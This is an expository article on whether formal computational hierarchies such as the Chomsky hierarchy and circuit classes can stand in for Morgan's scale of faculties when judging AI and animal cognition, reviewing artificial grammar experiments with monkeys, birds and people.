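# Formal Computational Hierarchies as a Scale of Cognitive Sophistication for AI

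## Morgan's scale of faculties and the formal orderings offered in its place

Morgan's canon is a rule of method in comparative psychology, the study of minds across species. A researcher following it may not explain an action by a higher mental faculty when a lower one would account for it. The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan published the rule in 1894, and students of animal behaviour have argued over it ever since. A similar problem arises in artificial intelligence. When a language model writes a correct proof, an observer may wonder whether explaining it requires anything like reasoning or only some simpler process. Applying the canon to this question requires a scale that ranks capacities from lower to higher. Morgan based his scale on evolution and human introspection, but neither provides a ranking of the processes inside a trained neural network.

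Computation theory, the mathematical study of what machines with given resources can do, has its own orderings. The best known, the Chomsky hierarchy, sorts patterns by the kind of memory a machine needs to recognise them. Others sort problems by the depth of the circuits that solve them, or by the time and memory a solution takes. Researchers have used these orderings to compare monkeys, birds, people and neural networks. Whether any of the orderings ranks what Morgan called a higher faculty depends first on what he meant by the term.

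### What Morgan ranked

Morgan, in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), forbade interpreting an action "as the outcome of the exercise of a higher psychical faculty" if a researcher could trace it to one "which stands lower in the psychological scale". He put sense experience near the bottom of that scale. It covers the associations an animal learns when one event regularly follows another, and the practical intelligence that uses them. He put reason, or intellectual thought, at the top, and later chapters of the book place the perception of relations between the two. A dog may fit its leap to the width of a ditch without attending to width as a relation between two banks. Perceiving the relation means making it an object of attention, and reasoning means drawing a conclusion from relations perceived in this way.

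Morgan's own dog illustrates his canon. The dog could open a gate by lifting the latch with his head. Halina (2026) recounts in *Morgan's Canon* that he first lifted it by accident, and that the lucky escape grew into a habit. Association explains this whole history, so the canon rules out crediting the dog with insight into how the latch worked, as a visitor who saw only the finished trick might have done.

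In the same chapter, Morgan refused to defend the canon on grounds of simplicity, though readers often take it for a version of Ockham's razor, the advice to prefer the simpler explanation. He conceded that crediting an animal with reason is often the simpler explanation, since one act of thought replaces a long series of accidents and habits. But he argued that divine creation is also a simpler explanation than evolution, and that a sudden rift in the earth's crust would be a simpler origin for the Grand Canyon than gradual erosion by a river.

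Morgan's positive argument rests on descent. Organisms have evolved to different grades of bodily complexity, mental complexity has grown along with it, and higher faculties have developed out of lower ones. A given animal may therefore not have reached the stage where some higher faculty appears, and researchers should not assume it has that faculty without good reason. In the 1903 edition, Morgan added that researchers may explain a particular act by a higher process if independent evidence already shows that the animal has that process.

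None of this gave Morgan a single ladder of animals. He compared three ways of measuring an animal against a human being:

- On the "method of levels", faculties come in fixed steps, and a dog matches us on the lowest, falls somewhat short on the next and lacks the highest.
- On the "method of uniform reduction", the dog has every human faculty, each shrunk in the same proportion.
- On the "method of variation", each faculty may be larger or smaller than ours independently of the rest, so the dog may surpass us in the lowest and fall short by different amounts in the others.

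Morgan thought variation was the most probable, because natural selection would develop whichever faculties were useful in an animal's way of life. He also thought it was the hardest to apply. If he was right, two animals can each exceed the other in some faculty, so that neither outranks the other, even though the faculties themselves have a fixed order. Mathematicians call a ranking that allows such incomparable pairs a partial order.

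### Modern readings of "lower"

Later psychologists kept the word "lower" but disagreed about what it meant. According to Halina, the most common reading today is "simpler", although Morgan rejected simplicity as a defence of his canon. Researchers also disagree about what makes one mental process simpler than another. Voudouris, in *Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealization* (2026), collected nine definitions from the literature. A process may count as simpler because it has fewer distinct sub-processes, consumes less energy, computes more efficiently, uses simpler mental representations or needs less experience to produce the behaviour. Other definitions depend on how old the process is in evolutionary terms, whether an ancestral species had it, how many species share it, or how closely it resembles human thought.

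These definitions conflict. Associative learning is simple on one definition because it is common across the animal kingdom, but complex on another because it needs a great deal of experience. The rankings are reversed for theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others, which is rare but lets an animal reach the same behaviour with much less learning. Counting processes and counting evolutionary changes can also give different results. Halina's example, which goes back to the philosopher Elliott Sober, is causal learning in chimpanzees. Assuming that chimpanzees lack a human-like form of it keeps the list of their faculties short, but assuming that they have it may require fewer evolutionary changes, since humans and chimpanzees share a recent ancestor.

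Defining a lower process as one that evolved earlier or that many species share stays closer to Morgan's argument. On this view, an explanation that appeals to a lower process starts with better odds of being true. But it is hard to find out which processes are widespread. Irina Mikhalevich, whose objection appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition*, pointed out that researchers who always prefer an associative explanation when the data allow one will find association everywhere. The apparent spread of association then results in part from the preference it is supposed to justify. Age is also an unreliable guide to complexity, because a later form can have lost an ability that an earlier one had. The flightless cormorant, for example, descends from birds that flew.

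Many experimenters draw the line between associative and cognitive processes. Associative learning covers classical conditioning, in which an animal learns to respond to one stimulus because it has regularly accompanied another, and operant conditioning, in which the consequences of an action make it more or less frequent. Cognitive processes include causal reasoning, planning and reliving past episodes. Studies of food-hoarding birds show how hard it is to draw this line from behaviour. Scrub jays that have eaten their fill of one food will search where they hid another, even when experimenters have secretly removed it. Many researchers took this and similar results as evidence that the birds recall particular past events.

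Brea, Clayton and Gerstner built two computer models of birds that hide food in 2023, and Voudouris describes both. Both models have a module that links each hiding place to its food and another that controls how hunger affects the bird's actions. They differ in how the bird decides where to hide food. In the first, the bird compares the present situation with an explicit list of remembered retrievals. In the second, it keeps only a preference for each place, which rises after a successful retrieval and falls after a failed one. Both models account for the results of 28 experiments. The researchers called the second model "simple associative learning" and the replay of past events a higher process. Morgan's canon would therefore favour the second model, but only for someone who already accepts that ranking.

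Some philosophers doubt that associative and cognitive processes are different in kind. Associative models can now reproduce textbook cases of cognition, and a single behaviour may need both kinds of process. Voudouris (2025), in *Analogies And The Associative-Cognitive Distinction In Comparative Psychology*, argues that the distinction arises because psychologists borrow some hypotheses from human psychology and others from learning theory, then mistake the two sources for two kinds of mind.

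The remaining way to read "higher" is as "more human-like." Mercado (2016), in *Interpretations without justification*, observed that when psychologists call a process "more sophisticated," they typically mean that adult humans evidently have it. On this reading, Morgan's canon is a safeguard against anthropomorphism, the careless attribution of human traits to other animals. This fits Morgan's worry that familiar explanations come too easily, but it fits less well with his method, in which the psychologist knows only one mind at first hand and must interpret every other by analogy with it. It also makes "higher" a measure of similarity to ourselves, and people tend to have an inflated idea of how they solve problems.

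Working scientists have mostly kept the canon without settling what it means. In *The hidden side of animal cognition research*, Farrar, Ostojić and Clayton (2021) found that over 70% of the researchers they surveyed at least somewhat agreed that the canon is important for interpreting experiments. Most of those who defended it in their own words defended an associated principle, such as parsimony or evolutionary history, and many warned against applying it blindly.

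Voudouris, Farrar and colleagues (2025), in *Morgan's canon and the associative–cognitive distinction today*, then surveyed 220 comparative psychologists. Around half said that the canon, the associative–cognitive distinction or both helped them design control experiments. Halina, who took part in the survey, reports that practitioners do not seem to regard the canon as drawing an associative–cognitive line, although much of the published argument assumes that they do. *Morgan's ghosts* (2025), a commentary in the same journal issue, concludes from the results that comparative psychologists are more flexible and less dogmatic than in the past. That comparison has to rest on older writings, since the survey recorded opinion at only one time.

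The survey is evidence of what helps researchers think of rival explanations, not of what helps them pick the true one. Voudouris argues that cognitive simplicity should serve only as a useful idealisation that prompts new hypotheses, and should carry no weight in choosing between them. To help with that choice, a scale would need some justification for its order.

### Why descent does not rank a trained network

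Morgan recognized that his method had limits. He imagined a chronometer that could reason and studied other timepieces, but could interpret them only in terms of its own works. Faced with another chronometer, it infers a psychology like its own. Faced with a kitchen clock, which has weights and a pendulum instead of a spring and a balance-wheel, it withholds judgment. Morgan left insects out of his book for the same reason, because their nervous systems differ so much from ours, and confined himself to the higher vertebrates. An artificial neural network differs from a human brain even more than an ant's nervous system does, and it shares no common ancestor with either.

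Each of the usual readings of "lower" is hard to apply to such a system. Ranking faculties by evolutionary age requires a line of descent in which later faculties develop from earlier ones. Network designs have publication dates, but a later design may lack the abilities of an earlier one, and engineers can copy components between designs at will. A process might also count as lower because it is more widespread, but how widespread it is among networks depends on what engineers have chosen to build.

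The label "associative" doesn't separate higher faculties from lower ones either. Training adjusts a network's weights (its numerical connection strengths) to reduce its errors, and in that sense everything the network can do has an associative origin, from completing a nursery rhyme to checking a proof. Human-likeness is also a poor guide, because language models learn by predicting text that people wrote and so tend to sound human whatever goes on inside them. Energy use doesn't help either, because a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, does much the same amount of arithmetic to produce the next token (a word or piece of a word) whether the question is easy or hard.

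A mathematical ordering avoids these difficulties because its definitions mention no species, ancestor or material. Comparative psychologists also have their own reasons to want one. Colin Allen, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, judged the field's concepts "insufficiently formalized to support rigorous science in the long run". Fitch and Friederici (2012), in *Artificial grammar learning meets formal language theory*, proposed automata theory as a remedy. They argued that it provides an explicit axis on which one can place any algorithm, and therefore the rule-governed abilities of a machine, an animal or a person. They included neural networks, since every well-defined computing system is an automaton of some kind. They did not claim that this is the best way to arrange the computations brains perform, and they expected neuroscience to produce better hierarchies in time.

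### Formal languages, automata and the four Chomsky levels

A formal language is a set of strings over a fixed alphabet. The alphabet's symbols can be letters, musical notes or syllables played to a monkey, and the strings need not mean anything. Recognising a language means telling its strings from all others. A grammar describes a language by rules for rewriting symbols until only symbols from the alphabet remain. An automaton is an idealised machine that reads a string and accepts or rejects it. Noam Chomsky showed in the 1950s that restricting the form of the rules yields four nested classes of language, each matching one kind of automaton.

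| Level | What a grammar rule may do | Matching automaton | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Replace one symbol by a letter, or by a letter and one further symbol | Finite-state automaton | (AB)^n: AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on |
| Context-free | Replace one symbol by any string | Pushdown automaton | A^n B^n: AB, AABB, AAABBB and so on |
| Context-sensitive | Replace a symbol in a way that depends on its neighbours, never shortening the string | Linear-bounded automaton | A^n B^n C^n: ABC, AABBCC and so on |
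| Recursively enumerable | Replace any string by any other | Turing machine | All computer programs that eventually halt |

A finite-state automaton has a fixed number of states and no other memory. Each letter it reads moves it from one state to another, and it accepts a string if it ends in one of the states designated as accepting. No such machine recognises A^n B^n. If a machine with ten states reads ten A's, there are eleven points to compare, one before the first A and one after each A. It must be in the same state at two of these points, say after three A's and after seven. From then on, it responds to the same letters in the same way in both cases. If it accepts three A's followed by three B's, it must therefore also accept seven A's followed by three B's, which is not in the language. The same argument applies to any fixed number of states.

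A finite-state automaton cannot keep an unlimited count, but distance alone is not an obstacle, a point that Fitch and Friederici say many people overlook. The automaton can check that a string begins and ends with the same letter, however many letters lie between, because it only has to store the first letter.

A pushdown automaton adds a stack, a memory in which the machine can reach only the item it stored last. For A^n B^n, it adds an item for every A and removes one for every B, and it accepts if the stack empties exactly when the string ends. To cover all the context-free languages, the machine must be nondeterministic, meaning it may have several permitted moves at a given point and accepts if any sequence of them succeeds. This use of the stack fails on A^n B^n C^n because the stack is empty once the machine has matched the B's, so nothing remains to check the C's against. A linear-bounded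 automaton can move back and forth on a tape as long as the input, so it can cross off one A, one B and one C on each pass until none is left.

A Turing machine has an unlimited tape. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which almost all computer scientists accept, it can compute anything that a mechanical procedure can. A system is Turing complete if it can compute everything a Turing machine can, given unlimited time and memory. At this level, there are some problems for which a machine can confirm every "yes" answer but not every "no". For example, a Turing machine can confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops, but if the program runs forever, the machine never gives an answer. Turing proved that no machine can correctly determine whether a program halts in every case.

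All three steps up the hierarchy are strict, meaning that each class contains languages the class below lacks. The last three examples in the table are such languages. The psychological scales never had an ordering this definite.

The hierarchy, however, sorts sets of strings, and a set of strings does not determine how a system processes them. Linguists call the set of strings a system produces or accepts its weak generative capacity, and the set of structures it assigns to those strings its strong generative capacity. In "old men and women", the adjective may apply to the men alone or to both, so two grammars can produce the phrase but differ in strong capacity because they assign it different structures. A^n B^n can also be handled in more than one way. One machine may pair the last A with the first B and work outwards, building nested pairs, while another may count the A's and the B's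 and compare the totals without pairing them. The two machines have the same weak capacity, so an experimenter who knows only which strings a subject accepts cannot tell which method it uses. If higher faculties involve grasping structure, strong capacity is closer to what a psychologist wants to know, but the Chomsky levels measure weak capacity.

### Circuits, depth and the classes from AC0 to P

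An automaton reads its input one symbol at a time, whereas a transformer takes in all its input tokens at once and passes them through a fixed stack of layers. In *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) therefore consider the Chomsky hierarchy better suited to recurrent networks, which update an internal state step by step, and prefer to measure transformers against circuits.

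A circuit is a set of logic gates wired together without loops. It takes bits as input, each gate computes a simple function of the bits that reach it, and a final gate outputs the answer. Kolaitis and Sengupta use NOT, AND, OR and majority gates, the last of which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Gates that do not depend on one another can work at the same time, so depth measures how many steps must happen in sequence even with unlimited parallel hardware.

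Because a circuit has a fixed number of input wires, recognising a language takes a family of circuits, one for each input length. Theorists usually require the family to be uniform, meaning that some simple procedure can construct the circuit for any given length. Without this condition, a designer could wire the answers to an uncomputable problem into the circuits one length at a time, and comparisons with ordinary machines would mean little.

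Five classes of problem form a chain, each contained in the next. In the table, "polynomial" means bounded by a fixed power of the input's length.

| Class | Resources allowed | A problem in the class |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Constant depth and polynomial size, with AND and OR gates that take any number of inputs | Adding two binary numbers |
| TC0 | The same, with majority gates as well | Parity: is the number of 1s odd? |
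| NC1 | Depth that grows as the logarithm of the input's length, with gates that take two inputs | Finding the value of a nested true-or-false formula |
| L | A program whose working memory grows as the logarithm of the input's length | Deciding whether a path joins two points in a network of two-way roads |
| P | A program whose running time is polynomial | Working out the output of a given circuit on a given input |

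AC0 lies inside TC0 because TC0 only adds majority gates. TC0 lies inside NC1 because two-input gates can count the 1s among n bits in logarithmic depth, and so can replace each majority gate. NC1 lies inside logarithmic space because a program can evaluate an NC1 circuit one branch at a time, storing only its place on a path of logarithmic length. Logarithmic space lies inside polynomial time because a program with logarithmic memory has only polynomially many possible configurations and would loop forever if it repeated one, so any such program that halts does so in polynomial time.

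Only the first of these inclusions is known to be strict. In the early 1980s Miklós Ajtai and, independently, Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser proved that no AC0 circuits compute parity. Most theorists believe that TC0, NC1, L and P all differ, but no one has proved it for any neighbouring pair. The levels of the circuit scale, unlike those of the Chomsky hierarchy, are therefore not all known to be distinct. Under common assumptions about numerical precision, a single pass through a transformer can solve only problems in TC0. This rules out the hardest problems in NC1 only if TC0 and NC1 differ.

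The two scales also rank languages differently, because a language that is hard for a machine that reads in sequence can be easy for one that processes every position at once, and vice versa. Parity is a regular language, recognised by an automaton with two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". It belongs to the lowest Chomsky level but lies outside AC0. A^n B^n C^n sits two levels higher in the Chomsky hierarchy but lies inside AC0, because it has at most one member of any given length. For strings of six letters, that member is AABBCC, so a circuit need only compare each position with the one letter allowed there and combine the results with an AND gate.

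### Four tests for a substitute scale

A formal ordering could be mathematically sound and still not serve the purpose Morgan intended for his scale. Whether it can serve that purpose depends on the answers to four questions.

A scale for AI has to compare transformers with recurrent networks, and it has to compare both with animals and people if it is to replace Morgan's scale. It may turn out to be a partial order, in which some pairs of systems can't be ranked because each does something the other cannot. Morgan's method of variation already allowed for this among animals. A partial order can still be informative, but Morgan's canon can't be used to choose between two explanations when neither is lower on the scale.

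The classes above are sets of languages, so they rank tasks and do not directly rank the systems that perform them. A^n B^n is harder than any regular language by Chomsky's measure, but a device that recognises it is not necessarily superior to every finite-state automaton. For example, a program that only checks A^n B^n cannot compute parity, which a two-state machine can. Theorists usually compare systems by their expressive capacity, which is what an architecture could compute under some setting of its weights. A particular trained network has only one setting, and it may have learned to compute far less than its architecture allows.

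Placing a real system on a formal hierarchy is difficult because the definitions concern strings of unlimited length, while every experiment is finite and every brain and computer has finite memory. Behaviour on strings also reveals at most a system's weak generative capacity, meaning which strings it can generate. Finding out how it generates them may require evidence about mechanism, from recordings of neurons or of a network's internal activity. Artificial systems have an advantage over Morgan's kitchen clock, because researchers can open them and inspect every part.

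A higher place in a formal hierarchy does not always correspond to a "higher faculty" in Morgan's sense. The two orderings sometimes seem to coincide. If the list of remembered retrievals in the replay model of food-hoarding birds can grow without limit, that model needs a kind of memory that the rival model, with its fixed set of preferences, does not need. A scale of memory would then rank the two as psychologists do. But a few lines of code that match opening brackets to closing ones also rank above every finite-state automaton, and nobody would credit them with reason.

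## Tamarins, starlings and the test for grammars beyond finite state

Linguists have held since the 1950s that no finite-state automaton can produce all the sentences of a human language. An English speaker who says "if" usually has to follow it with "then", and may put any number of phrases between the two, including another "if" with its own "then". A fixed number of states can't keep track of such pairs when they can be nested without limit. Animal signals seem to need less, since earlier research placed animal song no higher than the regular languages, according to De Santo and Rawski (2020) in *What can formal language theory do for animal cognition studies?*. The border between the regular and the context-free languages might therefore separate people from other species, and the Chomsky hierarchy became a scale for comparing animals' abilities.

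An animal's song is only part of the evidence, because many vertebrates learn to recognise sounds that they cannot learn to make, as Petkov and Wilson (2012) stress in *On the pursuit of the brain network for proto-syntactic learning*. Experimenters therefore borrowed artificial grammar learning from human psychology. They expose a subject to meaningless strings built according to a rule, then test whether it responds differently to new strings that break the rule than to new strings that follow it.

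### Monkeys and two voices

Fitch and Hauser (2004), in *Computational Constraints on Syntactic Processing in a Nonhuman Primate*, compared cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys, with university students. They used strings from the regular language (AB)^n, such as ABAB, and from the context-free language A^n B^n, such as AABB. Each A was one of eight syllables spoken by a woman, such as "ba", "di" or "yo", and each B was one of eight spoken by a man, about an octave lower. No syllable occurred twice in a string, and n was always two or three because earlier work had shown that tamarins could remember runs of three syllables.

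They reasoned that success on a finite set of strings could never prove that a subject had learned a context-free rule. Failure is easier to establish, but it means little unless the subject succeeds on an otherwise identical task. The two sets of strings therefore matched in length, syllables and loudness, and differed only in order.

One group of monkeys heard 60 strings of one kind played repeatedly for 20 minutes in the evening, and another group heard the other kind. The next morning, each monkey sat alone in a sound chamber and heard two more minutes of familiar strings, then eight new ones, four that followed the rule it had been hearing and four that followed the other group's rule. Monkeys tend to look towards a loudspeaker when a sound surprises them, so observers scored the looks from video without knowing which string was playing.

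The ten monkeys in the (AB)^n group looked in response to 72% of the strings that violated the pattern and 34% of those that fit it. The ten in the A^n B^n group looked in response to 29% of the violations and 31% of the strings that fit, showing no sign that they had learned the pattern. The students listened for less than three minutes and then judged whether new strings were the same as the old ones or different. They were right 93% of the time for (AB)^n and 85% for A^n B^n. Fitch and Hauser concluded that tamarins cannot spontaneously process a simple phrase structure, in which one part of a string depends on another some distance away.

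A limit to finite-state rules cannot by itself explain why the tamarins failed. After training on A^n B^n, they heard only two kinds of violation, ABAB and ABABAB. A finite-state automaton can tell these from AABB and AAABBB just by checking whether the second syllable is an A, so a monkey limited to finite-state rules could have passed. Fitch and Hauser suggested that the monkeys were tracking which syllables tend to follow which. But a monkey doing that should have noticed a woman's syllable following a man's within a string, which had never happened during its training. The psychologist Howard Nusbaum, quoted in UChicago Medicine's *Uniquely human component of language found in gregarious birds*, had the more general objection that "there are many ways for an experiment to fail."

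The students' success was equally ambiguous. They too could have passed by checking the second syllable.

### Starlings and the use of probe strings

In *Recursive syntactic pattern learning by songbirds* (2006), Gentner, Fenn, Nusbaum and colleagues tested European starlings, which sing long songs made of short recurring units called motifs. They used eight rattling motifs as the A's and eight warbling motifs as the B's. They rewarded a bird with food for responding to one kind of string, say AABB, and trained it not to respond to the other, ABAB.

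Nine of eleven birds learned the task, but slowly, taking about 30,000 trials on average, with a range of 9,400 to 56,200. Gentner and colleagues then tested the first four birds to reach steady performance by replacing all 16 training strings with new arrangements of the same motifs. The birds still told the two patterns apart, so they had not simply memorised the strings.

To find out what the birds had learned, Gentner and colleagues mixed in probe strings on a fifth of the trials, rewarding responses at random so that the birds could not learn the answers from the probes. The birds extended the distinction to strings with n equal to three and four. They also responded differently to strings with unequal numbers of As and Bs, such as ABBB and AAABB, than to most of the matched strings.

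Such probes matter because many simple strategies will separate AABB from ABAB. For each one, the table gives a string on which the strategy and the real rule give different results.

| Strategy | Revealing probe | Response under the strategy | Response under A^n B^n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept if the first two items are A's | AAAA | Accept | Reject |
| Accept if the last two items are B's | BBBB | Accept | Reject |
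| Accept if two A's occur together anywhere | BAAB | Accept | Reject |
| Accept if there is exactly one switch from A to B | ABBA | Accept | Reject |
| Accept unless a B is followed by an A | AAAB | Accept | Reject |
| Accept any number of A's followed by any number of B's | AAABB | Accept | Reject |
| Accept only the memorised patterns AABB and AAABBB | AAAABBBB | Reject | Accept |

A finite-state automaton can carry out every strategy in the table, alone or in combination. A bird that required two A's at the start and two B's at the end would correctly reject the first five probes and wrongly accept only AAABB. If it also required an even number of items, it would give the right answer to every probe in the starling experiment. AAAABB would expose that strategy, but Gentner and colleagues did not test it. They acknowledged that some finite-state grammar, "however heavily contrived", might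 account for their results. Longer strings would exclude more of these alternatives, but they soon strain a living subject's memory. Gerhard Jäger and James Rogers, quoted in Stabler's *Patterns and factors in natural systems* (2012), thought that tests with one to three embeddings were already close to the practical limit.

A subject can follow the A^n B^n rule by checking that the A's come before the B's and counting both to see whether the totals are equal. But counting goes beyond finite-state memory only if the count has no upper limit, and Fitch and Friederici report that many vertebrates can count exactly to about four or five.

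### The challenge from finches

A starling might also have learned what rattles followed by warbles sound like, without noticing any order that could apply to other sounds. Van Heijningen, de Visser and colleagues (2009) tested eight zebra finches for this in *Simple rules can explain discrimination of putative recursive syntactic structures*. They trained the birds to tell AABB from ABAB, as in the starling study, and the birds did well with new examples of the same types of sound. The researchers then kept the two orders but replaced both types of sound with unfamiliar ones. Seven of the eight birds had to learn the task again. One male kept responding correctly, so he had learned something about order that did not depend on the particular sounds.

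Probe strings suggested that even his rule was simple. He responded to about 24 of every 30 presentations of AABB and 23 of every 30 of BBBB, but only 8 of every 30 of AAAB, as would be expected if he listened for two B's at the end. Van Heijningen and colleagues probed three other birds. One seemed to go by whether a string began with two A's. The other two had learned to respond to ABAB, and they also responded to BBBB and ABBA but hardly ever to BAAB, apparently because they avoided any string with two A's in a row.

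These individual differences cast doubt on the starling results, because Gentner and colleagues had mostly reported averages. Suppose two birds attend to the start of a string and two attend to the end. A probe for either strategy will produce a strong effect in one pair and little or none in the other, so the average effect will be weaker than for the training strings. Gentner and colleagues had taken such a weakening as evidence against each strategy. Van Heijningen and colleagues added that the starlings still distinguished AAAA from ABBA well above chance, as they would if some relied on the first two motifs.

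The unequal strings are harder to explain away. A bird that attended to the start of a string, or to its end, would accept AAABB, yet the starlings treated it differently from AABB, AAABBB and AAAABBBB. They may have noticed that AAABB has an odd number of motifs, while the other three have an even number. The evidence from AABBB is weaker, since Gentner and colleagues reported that the birds distinguished it from AABB and AAAABBBB but did not report the same for AAABBB. The starlings may have compared the numbers of A and B motifs, but the experiment does not establish this.

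In 2011 Kentaro Abe and Dai Watanabe reported that Bengalese finches pick up such patterns without training. They played strings to the birds and measured how much the birds called in response to new ones. Fitch and Friederici replied that Abe and Watanabe seem not to have tested strings with unequal numbers of A's and B's, so a bird that expected any number of A's followed by any number of B's could have produced the same results. Other critics argued that the finches needed no grammar at all, because they could have been responding to how much each new string sounded like the familiar ones.

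Later work with pictures instead of sounds had a similar problem. Petkov and ten Cate (2019), in *Structured Sequence Learning*, describe an experiment in which keas (a parrot species) all solved the task by looking for a B followed by an A, while pigeons used a mixture of individual strategies. In their review of the field, Petkov and ten Cate found no unambiguous evidence that any animal had learned a hierarchically organised structure. They also warned against concluding that no animal can, since the animals could solve every training task by simpler means.

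### What people do with the same strings

People's success with A^n B^n does not show that they build nested phrases either. Perruchet and Rey, in *Does the mastery of center-embedded linguistic structures distinguish humans from nonhuman primates?*, repeated the human half of Fitch and Hauser's experiment, and their subjects learned to recognise the strings without using the nested pairs. In other experiments, which Fitch and Friederici review, people rejected strings with unequal numbers of A's and B's but did not notice when the wrong B went with a given A, so they had apparently counted. With enough training, people can also learn to match particular A's with particular B's, in either nested order or crossed order, where the first A goes with the first B.

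Much of the dispute over these experiments came from mistaking A^n B^n for a test of recursion, the embedding of a unit inside a larger unit of the same kind. A commentary published alongside the tamarin study presented it as one, and the title of the starling paper encouraged the same reading. Fitch and Friederici object that recognising A^n B^n shows only that a system has some memory beyond a finite set of states. That memory could be a counter, a stack or a tape, and none of these has to involve recursion.

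Some researchers responded by matching each A with a particular B, as the experiments on bracket ordering also do. The psychologists Shiro Ojima and Kazuo Okanoya argued in 2014 that even these strings cannot test whether a subject has learned syntactic hierarchy. A subject can match the pairs correctly without grouping them into phrases, just as someone can pair up shoes without treating one pair as part of another. Their objection concerns strong generative capacity, which these tests do not measure.

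### Too weak and too strong

Even a perfect test of A^n B^n would compare animals with people on a scale that fits human language poorly, because the context-free level is too weak. Swiss German, for example, allows a series of nouns followed by a series of verbs in which the first noun goes with the first verb, the second with the second and so on. A stack returns the most recent item first, so it cannot match these crossed pairs. Most researchers now place human languages slightly above the context-free level, in a class called mildly context-sensitive, which is not one of Chomsky's original four.

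The levels are also too strong, because each contains languages that no person could learn. Fitch and Friederici give the example of the Manhattan phone book, a finite list that a finite-state automaton can store but no person could memorize. So a person who speaks Swiss German still cannot learn every language at the lower levels, and a monkey's success with (AB)^n does not show that it could learn every regular language.

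A higher level also doesn't always mean more work. *Does Formal Complexity Reflect Cognitive Complexity?* compares how many steps the standard methods take to recognise each class. The number grows in proportion to the length of the string for regular languages, and can grow with the cube of the length for context-free languages in general. But these are upper limits for whole classes, and some context-free languages take far fewer steps. A machine with a counter can check A^n B^n in a single pass, which is one reason people find it easy.

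### Grades within the regular languages

If most of what animals do falls within the regular languages, the Chomsky hierarchy puts nearly all of it on one level. In 2012, Jäger and Rogers set out finer divisions within that level. The lowest contains languages that a device can recognise by sliding a small window along the string. For (AB)^n, a window two items wide is enough. The device checks that the string begins with A and ends with B, and that no two neighbours are alike.

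Rogers, in *Cognitive Complexity in the Sub-Regular Realm*, uses the example of Yawelmani Yokuts, a Native American language of California that does not allow three consonants in a row. A window three sounds wide can enforce that rule. He contrasts it with an invented rule against runs with an odd number of consonants. Like parity, the invented rule is regular, but no window of fixed width can enforce it, because the run may be longer than the window.

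On this finer scale, the tamarins' success is less impressive. They had learned a pattern from the lowest level of the regular languages, and Miyagawa (2021), in *Revisiting Fitch and Hauser's Observation That Tamarin Monkeys Can Learn Combinations*, doubts that they had learned even that. He suggests that they recognised a two-part combination, AB, of a kind that some monkeys use in the wild. Putty-nosed monkeys, for example, give a series of "pyow" calls followed by a series of "hack" calls, and never go back to "pyow". Miyagawa takes this as evidence against a finite-state grammar, because such a grammar could allow the return. But it can also forbid it, so the calls fit a regular language.

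Petkov and Wilson proposed a gradient of complexity below the context-free level, based partly on what animals sing. It starts with single calls, then pairs of calls, then fixed chains like the zebra finch's song. Songs that branch or repeat an element a variable number of times, like those of Bengalese finches and humpback whales, rank above these. Songs in which the same element occurs in several places, and what follows it depends on what came before, rank higher still. Petkov and Wilson admitted that they could not always rank one elaboration above another, so the gradient is to that extent a partial order.

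The finer scale does show differences that the Chomsky levels miss. Petkov and ten Cate describe experiments in which marmosets and macaques heard nonsense words arranged by a rule that allowed several possible successors to some words. The marmosets responded mainly to whether a test string resembled one they had already heard. The macaques noticed unusual transitions throughout the strings and judged new strings correctly. Because the language was regular for both species, only the finer scale can show that the macaques learned more of it.

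Fitch and Friederici treat the Chomsky hierarchy as one explicit dimension among several, and defend it as the one that researchers in different fields already understand. They also think a failure to count and compare is informative, even if human grammar does not work by counting. A species that cannot compare the sizes of two groups of sounds probably lacks some of the memory that a human language requires. To study how subjects link particular items, they recommend replacing A^n B^n with two other languages. In one, the second half of each string mirrors the first, as in ABBA, which a stack can handle. In the other, the second half copies the first, as in ABAB, which requires more than a stack.

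The hierarchy of grammars does not capture some differences between species. Petkov and ten Cate report that zebra finches and budgerigars both learned to tell strings of the form XYX from strings of the form XXY, but only the budgerigars still recognised the patterns when the experimenters switched to new sounds. With a fixed set of sounds, each pattern is just a short list of three-item strings, so it is among the simplest regular languages. The budgerigars had applied a relation between sounds to sounds they had never heard. That ability is closer to Morgan's perception of relations than anything the step from (AB)^n to A^n B^n measures.

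## Nested brackets in monkeys, crows and people

A better test than A^n B^n has to match each A to its own B and allow several kinds of error. Ferrigno, Cheyette and colleagues (2020) used brackets to build such a test in *Recursive sequence generation in monkeys, children, U.S. adults, and native Amazonians*. Opening brackets serve as the As and closing brackets as the Bs, and shape and colour show which two belong together. The subject has to produce a whole sequence instead of accepting or rejecting one, so its errors give some evidence of its strategy.

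### The bracket task and its results

Ferrigno and colleagues trained subjects to touch four brackets, shown at random places on a touchscreen, in a fixed order. The two training lists were { ( ) } and { [ ] }. A wrong touch ended the trial with a buzzer and a short pause, while a completed list produced a chime and, for monkeys, food or juice. Once a subject knew both lists, the experimenters mixed in transfer trials with the two inner pairs, ( ) and [ ], which had never appeared together. They accepted any order on these trials, so the subject could not learn the answer from the feedback.

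The transfer trials distinguish three strategies. A subject that has learned to nest one pair inside another will produce ( [ ] ) or [ ( ) ]. A subject that has learned only how early each bracket comes will touch both opening brackets first but have no basis for choosing between the closing ones, so it will produce the crossed order ( [ ) ] as often as the nested one. A subject that has learned only which bracket follows which will keep each pair together, as in ( ) [ ]. Four brackets can be ordered in 24 ways, two of them nested, so random touching gives a nested order about 8% of the time.

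The subjects were three rhesus macaques, 50 US children aged three to five, ten US undergraduates, and a group of adults from the Tsimane', an Indigenous people of Bolivia. The Tsimane' adults had about four years of village schooling on average and used printed cards instead of a screen. Liao, Brecht and colleagues later gave the same test to two carrion crows (*Recursive sequence generation in crows*, 2022).

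| Group | Nested responses on the first transfer test | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US adults | 224 of 240 | 93% |
| Tsimane' adults | 157 of 251 | 63% |
| US children | 217 of 500 | 43% |
| Crows | 80 of 212 | 38% |
| Macaques | 47 of 180 | 26% |
| Random touching | 2 of 24 possible orders | 8% |

Ferrigno and colleagues excluded 16 Tsimane' adults and 15 children who had not learned the training lists, so the human shares apply only to people who had learned them.

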